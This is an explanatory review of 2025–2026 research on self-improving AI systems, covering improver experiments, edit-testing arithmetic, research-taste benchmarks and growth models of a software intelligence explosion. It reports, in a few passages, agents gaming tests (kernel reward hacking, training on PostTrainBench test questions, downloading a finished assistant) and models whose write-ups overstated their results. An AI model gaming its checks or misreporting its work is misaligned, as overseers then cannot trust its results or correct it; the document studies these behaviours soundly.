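*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues, uses the word "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system. An improver can produce better and better agents without getting better itself. If an agent's score rises from 20 to 30 in one round and from 30 to 40 in the next, an unchanged improver could have produced both gains. To find out whether the improver has got better, researchers have to give the old and new improvers the same starting agent and budget, and compare how much each raises the agent's score.

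In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the task and the improvement work are both coding, so skill at one should carry over to the other. Skill at writing poetry would not carry over to editing code in this way. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into a single program, and lets the system edit both. The system ran for 100 rounds on two jobs, predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. On test tasks, its prediction accuracy rose from zero to 71%, and its score for robot rewards rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

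Next they tested the improver by itself on a new task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They had each version of the improver produce 50 grading agents, without letting the improver itself change. The best agent from the original improver typically scored zero, while the improver from the earlier runs produced an agent that gave the right grade 63% of the time. Transferring only the improver brought almost the whole benefit, while transferring only the task agent brought little. During the earlier runs, the system had added a memory that lasted from one round to the next and a way to track which changes had worked, both of which are useful for almost any task.

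This is direct evidence that a system became better at improving, though the size of the jump is misleading. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so an improver could gain a lot by fixing the format. In a longer test of 200 rounds, with the improver free to change again, the transferred agents gave the system a head start. It finished at 64%, compared with 61% for a system that started from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers started from a good human-designed grader, the system raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56% to 60%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

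Srikanth and colleagues tried something closer to Good's idea, using agents whose task is AI research. In their system, AIDE², an inner agent tries to improve code, such as a program that trains a small model, and an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's scaffold. The system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent then produces solutions that do better on hidden data. Every version of the inner agent gets the same budget in dollars, so a rewrite can't be kept just because it makes the agent spend more.

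In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had spent two years developing a research agent that scored 0.749. The final agent matched or beat the company's agent on four outside benchmarks. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

Some of the changes were clearly useful. The original agent put its entire history into many of its prompts, while the final agent used a short summary, which made typical prompts at least seven times shorter on every outside benchmark. Another change added a rule to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it never altered a choice.

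The outer agent, built by Weco's staff, did not change during the run. The seven rewrites therefore show that a fixed improver can keep finding improvements, but not that the improver got better. To test that, the researchers used the inner agent from step 47 as the outer agent and compared it with the human-built one. They call this the "ignition test", because gains can speed up only if the improved agent is also better at making the next round of improvements. Each agent completed three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The self-improved agent reached its final level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive. A clear answer would take many more runs, which they judged too expensive.

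### Changing the weights

A scaffold can help a model make better use of what it knows, but it cannot add to what is stored in the weights. The simplest way for a model to change its weights is to write its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes settings, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be. SEAL uses the self-edit in a standard training program to produce a changed copy of the model, then tests whether the copy does better. It then trains the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that worked.

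In one experiment, the model read a passage, wrote statements that followed from it, and trained on those statements. It then had to answer questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on statements from SEAL. SEAL's statements were also more useful than ones written by GPT-4.1.

A second experiment used visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC. For each self-edit, a small model chose how to vary the example puzzles, such as by rotating or reflecting them, and which training settings to use. The researchers tested five self-edits on each of eight new puzzles. Before the model had practised writing self-edits, 8 of the 40 (20%) led to a correct answer. Afterwards, 29 (72.5%) did. Without any change to its weights, the model solved none of the puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve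 with the right training, and settings designed by people still worked better than SEAL's.

SEAL gets better at improving itself in a narrow sense, because it practises changing its own weights. But it cannot change how it practises. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rebuilds the scaffold. SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, and the rule that turns them into new weights is fixed. The test is also fixed, and it covers one passage or one puzzle at a time. Better notes on a passage help the model answer questions about that passage, which is a much narrower gain than becoming a better AI researcher.

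### Changing training code and chip code

Code that trains a network has a wider reach, because improving it can benefit every later model. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs of many kinds, including fast methods for the arithmetic that neural networks rely on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes to the code, and the highest-scoring correct versions go into a database that later changes build on. The database also keeps some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

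One of AlphaEvolve's first successes was in matrix multiplication. Much of the computing time in neural networks goes to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, so a method that needs fewer steps could make training cheaper. AlphaEvolve tried 54 sizes of matrix. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of them and found a better one for 14. Most of the gains were small, such as a reduction from 33 multiplications to 32 for one size and from 66 to 63 for another. Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, because chips also take time to move numbers around.

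Later rounds of an AlphaEvolve run start from better programs, but the language models that propose changes to them do not improve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the search uses existing language models without training them on the problem. A faster way to multiply matrices could help AlphaEvolve only if a company used it to train a better language model and then put that model into AlphaEvolve. Each such cycle would take as long as developing a new model.

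The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published an even simpler loop in 2026. An agent edits a single piece of work, such as a training program, and keeps each edit that improves a score on held-back data. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as the simplest approach to automated search, since it keeps neither a tree of alternatives nor a population of programs. The program may improve many times, but the agent that edits it stays the same. A later system, Bilevel Autoresearch, adds an outer loop that changes how the inner loop searches. Liu and colleagues caution that better search results alone do not show that a search method has improved.

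Kernels are small programs, one level below the training code, that carry out single operations on a chip. A better kernel makes a network run faster without changing what the network has learned. Kernels should be ideal for self-improvement because speed is easy to measure, but the measurement can mislead. Srikanth and colleagues had the AIDE² agents write kernels to run as fast as possible in an isolated test, then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a case as "reward hacking" when the gain in the test did not carry over. Self-improvement reduced the rate of reward hacking from 55% of cases with the original agent to 32% with the final one, even though nobody had selected for this.

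The growing speedups in Anthropic's test of new Claude models also came from edits to training code. But Anthropic trained each of those models, and no single system improved itself from one result to the next.

### Do the gains run out?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi claimed that every experiment designed to test the idea of an intelligence explosion had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then rapidly levelled off. The main example was OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose gains, according to El Louadi, stop after two to four extra steps of reasoning. But a model that reasons for longer about a question is not changing itself, because its weights and scaffold stay the same.

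In their study of introspection, Zhang and colleagues make a more careful version of the claim, finding that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. They cite Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, and which stops helping after a few attempts. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse. This is good evidence about loops in which a model judges its own work, but the systems that kept improving for longer all had an outside test.

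Taken literally, the claim about one or two cycles was already false when El Louadi made it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from six months earlier, was still producing better agents after round 56. In 2026, AIDE² accepted its seventh rewrite at step 85. But a round in these systems is a single proposal, and most proposals fail. Eighty rounds may include only a handful of real improvements, so the number of rounds is weak evidence of how long a system can keep improving.

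The most informative results come from MetaRSI-v1, a system that Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. It can change its training data, its scaffold and its weights, and in each round it makes a series of changes within a fixed budget. The researchers applied it to an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also proposed and planned all the changes. In the first round, the average score on four benchmarks rose by 10.9 percentage points. When the system could use only one kind of change, scaffold edits added 6.6 points, weight changes 3.9 and new data 2.8. Deeper changes did not necessarily produce larger gains, at least with the light form of training that the researchers used.

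They then continued for four more rounds with two versions of the system. One kept its original improver, and the other rewrote the improver's instructions after each round. Both entered the second round with the same model and budget, so this was a fair test of the improvers. The original improver added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. This is the clearest measurement so far of a system becoming better at improving itself, although rewriting the improver drew on a separate budget.

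The gains still shrank, which shows that a system can get better at making improvements while its progress slows. By the fifth round, the version with the original improver was adding 0.7 points and the version with the rewritten improver was adding 1.4. Over all five rounds, they gained 20.7 and 26.2 points respectively. The rewritten improver was about one and a half times as effective, which raised the total and delayed the levelling off but did not offset the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

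Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They could access these models only through the companies' interfaces, so the weights stayed fixed and each model worked on its own scaffold and data. In the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The last column of the table is calculated from the average scores.

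| Round | Average score before the round | Gain in points | Share of remaining failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 7.3 | 37% |
| 2 | 87.3% | 2.8 | 22% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 1.2 | 12% |

Some slowdown is unavoidable on a test with a maximum score of 100%, since a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points. But each round also removed a smaller share of the remaining failures, which the score limit alone does not explain. Those remaining tasks were probably the hardest, so the table does not show whether gains shrank because the system was running out of ways to improve or because few easy tasks were left. The result does fit Ord's expectation that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold will level off.

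El Louadi also objected that even in an evolving system, people define what the system may change and how to score the result. This objection holds up better and is still largely true. In MetaRSI-v1, no part of the system can change the final test or the rule for releasing a new version, and the agent that rewrites the improver's instructions never changes itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the tests fixed and, in their main experiments, the method of choosing parents. They did so partly for safety, since a system that can edit its own test can raise its score without getting better at anything.

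The need for good tests also limits where these loops can run. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working self-improvement loops across 22 fields. In 53 of the loops, a computer could check the result by running a test, by simulation or by reproducing a known finding. Law had one narrow loop, and history and philosophy had none. Much of AI research lies in between, because a program's speed is easy to measure but the value of a research direction is not. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak (*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, 2026) that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems. Yang also pointed out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

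None of these systems trained a new large model to replace the one it ran on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered letting the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own training program, but left it for later because training such a model takes so much computing power. Their results give some idea of what that step could add. Eighty rounds of editing had brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50% on SWE-bench. When the researchers put Anthropic's next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the scaffold those edits had produced, it scored 59.5% with no further editing. The newer model scored only 19% in the original scaffold, so its higher score also depended on the improved scaffold.

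## How capable must an AI be for its changes to keep helping?

Self-improving systems discard most of their own ideas. AIDE², for example, kept only seven of the 99 rewrites it tried, and it improved because a test caught the failures. How well an AI can improve itself therefore depends on both the quality of its proposals and how reliably the good ones are identified. The AI must also be able to do every kind of work that limits progress. If it writes excellent code but cannot choose what to try next, a person has to choose, and that person's speed limits how fast the AI improves.

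### When edits do more harm than good

Suppose an AI proposes 100 edits to itself. Ten would each make it 1% better, and the other 90 would each make it 1% worse. If it made all of them, it would lose more than half its ability.

If the AI used a test that passed 90% of the helpful edits and 5% of the harmful ones, it would keep nine helpful edits and, on average, 4.5 harmful ones, for a net gain of 4.5. If the test passed 10% of the harmful edits, the AI would keep nine of each and gain nothing. At 20%, it would keep twice as many harmful edits as helpful ones and get steadily worse, even though every edit it kept had passed the test.

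Let *p* be the share of proposals that help, *s* the share of helpful edits that the test passes, and *q* the share of harmful edits that it passes. If helpful and harmful edits are equally large, the AI improves on average when

*p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *q*

The AI makes the easy improvements first, so *p* tends to fall over time. The table shows how this changes the balance of helpful over harmful edits, with *s* fixed at 90%.

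| Helpful edits among 100 proposals | Test passes 2% of harmful edits | Test passes 5% | Test passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +7.2 | +4.5 | 0 |
| 5 | +2.6 | −0.3 | −5.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −3.1 | −8.0 |

In the middle column, relying on a test that was good enough at the start eventually makes the AI worse, although neither the test nor the AI's ability to use it has changed. To keep improving, an AI therefore needs stricter tests as good ideas become rarer.

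One remedy is to test each edit twice and keep only those that pass both times. If harmful edits pass by luck, two tests that each let through 5% of them will together let through only 0.25%, while 81% of the helpful edits will pass both. With two helpful edits in every 100, the number of helpful edits kept minus the number of harmful ones rises from −3.1 to +1.4. The second test adds little computing time for a program that runs in seconds, but a lot for a training run that takes weeks.

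Testing a change twice doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In *PostTrainBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents turn raw language models into useful assistants, some agents trained their model on the test questions or downloaded a finished assistant instead of making one. Such a change passes however many times it is tested. Liu and colleagues warn that poor feedback can also lead a system to alter a part that wasn't causing the problem, and that such mistakes can build up over repeated rounds.

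### Does an AI have to understand itself?

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann was puzzled that machines build only simpler machines, while living things can have descendants more complex than themselves. He proposed a critical level of complexity below which machines make only simpler machines and above which they can make more complex ones. In a July 2026 study of introspection, Zhang and colleagues propose a similar "introspection threshold" for self-improving AI. To cross it, an AI must be able to simulate its own workings well enough to find and correct its faults.

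Zhang and colleagues start from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. It says that for any computable procedure that turns one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. They choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified version. The theorem guarantees that some program can do all this to itself. Its output is a new program, which can repeat the process.

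They prove three main results about such programs. The first is that a chain of self-edits can lead from one of them to any other program. In the proof, the program accepts every edit and works through all possible texts in order until it reaches the right one. The result shows that the program can change any part of itself, but it does not show whether any edit is an improvement.

The second result is that a program able to make any chosen edit to itself must contain a full description of itself and a way to read it. This theorem does not apply if someone gives the program a copy of its own code, which an AI company could easily do. Zhang and colleagues accept this exception, but they would not call such a program autonomous.

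According to the third, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. The same limit applies to software testing, yet engineers can often tell whether a new version of a program is faster than the previous one.

The threshold is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues have not proved that a system without introspection must stall, and they say that a system with it could still fail to improve if it judged or chose its edits badly. The evidence they review on introspection in today's language models is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had trained on records of that behaviour, but a study of 21 models found no sign of such privileged knowledge. A model also could not read its own weights, because they are far too large to fit into the text it can consider at one time.

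An AI that improves by trial and error does not need this self-knowledge. The introspection threshold, if it exists, applies to a system that works entirely alone. An AI inside a company can get its code, tests and computers from other people, and it mainly needs skill at research.

### The step that limits the rest

AI research involves many kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided the workflow of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. An AI that did all but one of them perfectly would still have to wait for people to do the remaining one.

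The last part of AI research to be automated may well be deciding what to work on. According to the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, AI systems in some projects already propose and test their own ideas, but people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers call this judgement "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

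The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects taste to keep self-improvement from becoming a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay published on Interconnects in about March 2026, he accepts that AI will automate much of the engineering and the simpler research. But a runaway loop also requires each improvement to lead to bigger ones without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent this and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

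The first source of friction is that AI is good at improving one number at a time. For example, an agent can reduce a model's error on text held back from training, but people may not find the resulting model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, more than 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance. Lambert also recalls that "AutoML", software that automatically searched for better network designs, generated excitement but never changed the work of a doctoral student in the field.

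Lambert's second source of friction is the difficulty of finding enough useful work for more and more agents. A researcher who starts directing three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions. The third source of friction, which Lambert considers small, is that people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

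Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but does not measure them, and a self-improvement loop can lose a lot at each step and still accelerate. The claim that researchers' intuition will remain the bottleneck is easier to check, and three groups tested parts of it later in 2026.

### What the 2026 tests found

In TasteVal, an AI model acts as the researcher, taking a problem and describing experiments to run. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the first model's programming skill doesn't affect the result. The eight tasks include choosing data to train a language model on and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use one H100, a chip for training AI, for up to 40 hours.

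Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions. At least two attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

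A model can therefore design experiments more efficiently than experts when someone else has set the problem and supplied a quick, accurate score. To see how much the score mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, in four of the tasks and told the model only that a score existed. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. No experts attempted the harder version, so the model may compare better with people on it than 0.54 suggests.

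The models also had a weakness that makes bad edits harder to catch. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, whereas the strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Models are getting better, though, at judging experiments before they are run. When predicting the results of TasteVal experiments, the best models are about halfway between the accuracy of always guessing that the score won't change and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

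Epoch AI set a harder problem, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the model had not been exposed to. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models had already been exposed to the method and did better, but did not fully solve the task.

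*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own thinking and further credit for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then graded the result on a scale from 1 to 6. The papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

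The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the collaborators the researchers had asked for predictions. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled those the human authors had started with. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time writing a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed.

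AI reviewers warned the agents about many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, which would help with catching bad changes. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good at judging them.

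The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. When the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, it failed in many of the same ways.

AI can use experiments better than an expert and still fail to match a published method or produce an acceptable paper. This is only partly because the three groups tested different models. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the experts' level. Fable 5's 2% may be a poor measure of its ability because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited what that model can do in advanced AI research.

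The tests differ in how much of the research people had done in advance. TasteVal's designers chose the problem, the data and the measure of success. The Epoch AI test had a clear goal but required a new method. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents little more than a question, so the agents had to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon a plan.

The human standards differ too. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' TasteVal solutions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so a model could beat the experts by tuning and combining known methods better. Epoch AI compared the models it tested with a human method that had already succeeded, which leaves out the human ideas that failed, so a score of 15% does not mean that a model is 15% as good as a human researcher.

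None of the three tests covers the choice of problem, which is probably the hardest part of taste to measure. Anthropic has tried to measure it with a benchmark called TASTE, which contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A test of edit quality that was wrong nearly a quarter of the time would accept far too many bad edits.

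By late 2026, AI could improve training code or a well-defined part of a model when it had a reliable score to guide it. It had not shown in these tests that it could manage a whole research project or invent a major new method. How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much progress comes from new ideas rather than steady tuning, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the proportions at leading companies.

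### Is the threshold sharp?

Small differences in skill can have large effects when a loop runs many times. With the test that passes 90% of helpful edits and 5% of harmful ones, an AI whose proposals help 4.5% of the time gets about 0.7% worse with every 100 proposals, while one whose proposals help 6% of the time gets about 0.7% better. After 100 such rounds, the first AI has lost about half its ability and the second has about doubled its ability. The shift from decline to growth is gradual, because each round has almost no effect near the break-even rate.

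Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that self-improvement should arrive gradually. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that is poor at it. Each will speed up research a little more than the last. By the time the excellent one appears, earlier systems will already have changed the world, and its lead over them will be modest.

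Research could speed up suddenly even if AI improves smoothly, because research may depend on a step that AI cannot yet do. Imagine a project that takes ten days, with nine for coding and experiments and one for a person to decide what to try. If AI cuts the nine days to almost nothing, the project takes about one day, and further progress in coding barely shortens it. If an AI then learns to make the decision in an hour, research goes about 24 times faster.

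Christiano anticipates this objection in his essay. He argues that people will be adding little to a process by the time they leave it completely, because nobody would wait for an AI to equal them before using it. In the example, an AI whose decisions were a quarter as good as a person's could make 24 a day, which is worth six days of the person's work. A company would switch as soon as the AI's decisions were each worth more than a twenty-fourth of the person's. The switch itself would not change the pace, which would then rise gradually as the AI's judgement improved.

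This answer works if even bad decisions have some value and experiments use few enough resources that some can be wasted. It fails if work below a certain standard is worth nothing. Open-ended research may be like that, since twenty-four rejected papers do not add up to a solution. A jump is also possible if a company keeps requiring human approval long after its AI has become the better judge, and then drops the rule.

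Improvement looks gradual in the available measurements. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier was 0.03 for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 0.07 for OpenAI's o1, 0.84 for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 5.5, with no sudden jump as models passed the experts' level. But the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the models' final solutions doubled about every 15 months throughout.

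Efficiency can rise quickly without a sudden jump. Four doublings in a year, for example, would make a model 16 times as efficient with experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that their tasks run on a single chip and can be scored quickly and reliably, and that progress could slow once further gains require new ideas.

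## How strongly must improvements compound?

An AI that can improve itself may still gain very little from doing so. If its gains halve each round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, its ability never rises more than about 21% above where it started. If the *n*th gain is instead 10% divided by *n* (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on), its ability grows without limit. But doubling that ability takes about 620 rounds, or about twelve years at one round a week.

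The gains in both series are fixed in advance. In a feedback loop, each gain changes how much research the AI can do, so later gains depend on earlier ones.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with imaginary AIs that only write research papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have made AI software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, the four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

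If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between shrinking and growing doubling times is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation for this kind of process in 1995 to describe technological progress in whole economies. Several recent models of self-improving AI start from it:

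progress = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and progress is how much it rises in a given time, such as a month.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.
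- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

A company with human researchers has to hire more of them to raise *L*. A company with AI researchers gets more labour from the same chips whenever its AI becomes more efficient:

*L* = compute × *A*

Putting this into the first equation and dividing by *A* gives the percentage rate at which efficiency grows:

growth rate of *A* = δ × compute^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

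If compute stays fixed, only *A* changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate then rises with *A* if λ is larger than β, so progress accelerates, and falls if λ is smaller, so progress slows. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research and write it as *r*, so the condition for acceleration is *r* > 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 at the same point, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, the usual *r* is 3 and Ord's is 1.4.

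The model measures only how much AI labour a company can run. Ord points out that it therefore describes a labour explosion, in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Real AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, so the model may understate what they can achieve.

### Accelerating from a slow start

The table shows what the equation implies for different values of β, with compute fixed and λ = 0.6. Ten doublings make an AI about a thousand times as efficient.

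| β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes six months | Ten doublings if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times | 100 months | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 60 months | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 45 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.76 times | 23 months | 4 months |

When Eth and Davidson wrote in early 2025, AI software was doubling in efficiency roughly every six months. From that starting speed, an *r* of 1.2 produces self-sustaining acceleration, but ten doublings still take 45 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace. Even with an *r* of 3, the first year brings fewer than two and a half doublings.

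The starting speed can matter more than whether progress accelerates. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* is only 0.8, eight doublings occur in the first year, even though each takes longer than the last. The loop with an *r* of 3 and a six-month start needs about two years to catch up. So passing the threshold is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a fast takeoff.

Progress might start quickly because research labour would jump when AI took over from people. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider an AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that progress depends equally on labour and on experimental compute, which stays fixed, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of only 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having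 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a further factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, which is smaller because some work is duplicated. The 900-fold increase in labour therefore makes research about 15 times faster.

Davidson and Houlden used guesses from AI researchers, whose answers implied that software progress would speed up tenfold or 28-fold, depending on how interviewers phrased the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements before this one arrived.

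### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate their ratio, *r*, from a field's history. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In a field where efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort doubles every twelve, *r* is 12/9, or about 1.3.

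Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* for several kinds of software, using statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps. Their estimate was about 0.8 for chess programs, and higher but very uncertain for the other software.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
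| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 | 0.3–3.1 |

Only the range for logic problems lies entirely above 1, and programs that solve these problems don't usually use neural networks. Computer vision is the most relevant field in the table. The researchers measured research effort there by counting the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks.

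A count of authors may be the wrong measure of research effort. In chess, for example, effort could mean the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows faster, which makes *r* look smaller. Both counts leave out the growing amount of computing power available for experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains a field's progress significantly better than the assumption that effort makes no difference. This is a serious weakness in estimates that people use to predict what a sudden increase in effort would do.

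Eth and Davidson started from the computer vision estimate and raised it because it leaves out software improvements that make AI more capable, not just more efficient, and improvements developers make to a model after its main training, such as a better scaffold. Their best guess was an *r* of about 1 to 4, though they warned that holding hardware fixed might reduce it significantly. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden tried to quantify each adjustment.

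| Adjustment | *r* after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware that opens up new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software advances up to 2030 | 1.2 |

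The upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel, so the final figure is close to the first one. Each step involves a good deal of judgement. For the first adjustment, small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden used 2. (Their *r* also differs slightly from λ/β, because they multiply the ratio by labour's share of research, which they put at a half.)

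They gave *r* a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of a median of 1.2, which implies a 58% chance that *r* is above 1. If they had left out the last adjustment and used a median of 1.7 with the same spread, the chance would have been 74%. A median of 0.9 would have made it 45%. The data do not rule out any of these medians, so the probability of an acceleration depends heavily on the adjustments.

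*r* also changes during the process. No amount of research can make an AI infinitely efficient on fixed hardware, so Davidson and Houlden lower *r* a little after every doubling until it reaches zero at an assumed limit. With their central values, the first doubling after AI takes over the research takes about 11 days. Doubling times shorten to about 10 days and then lengthen, because *r* falls below 1 after about seven doublings. Roughly 26 doublings occur in the first year, compared with four a year at the recent pace.

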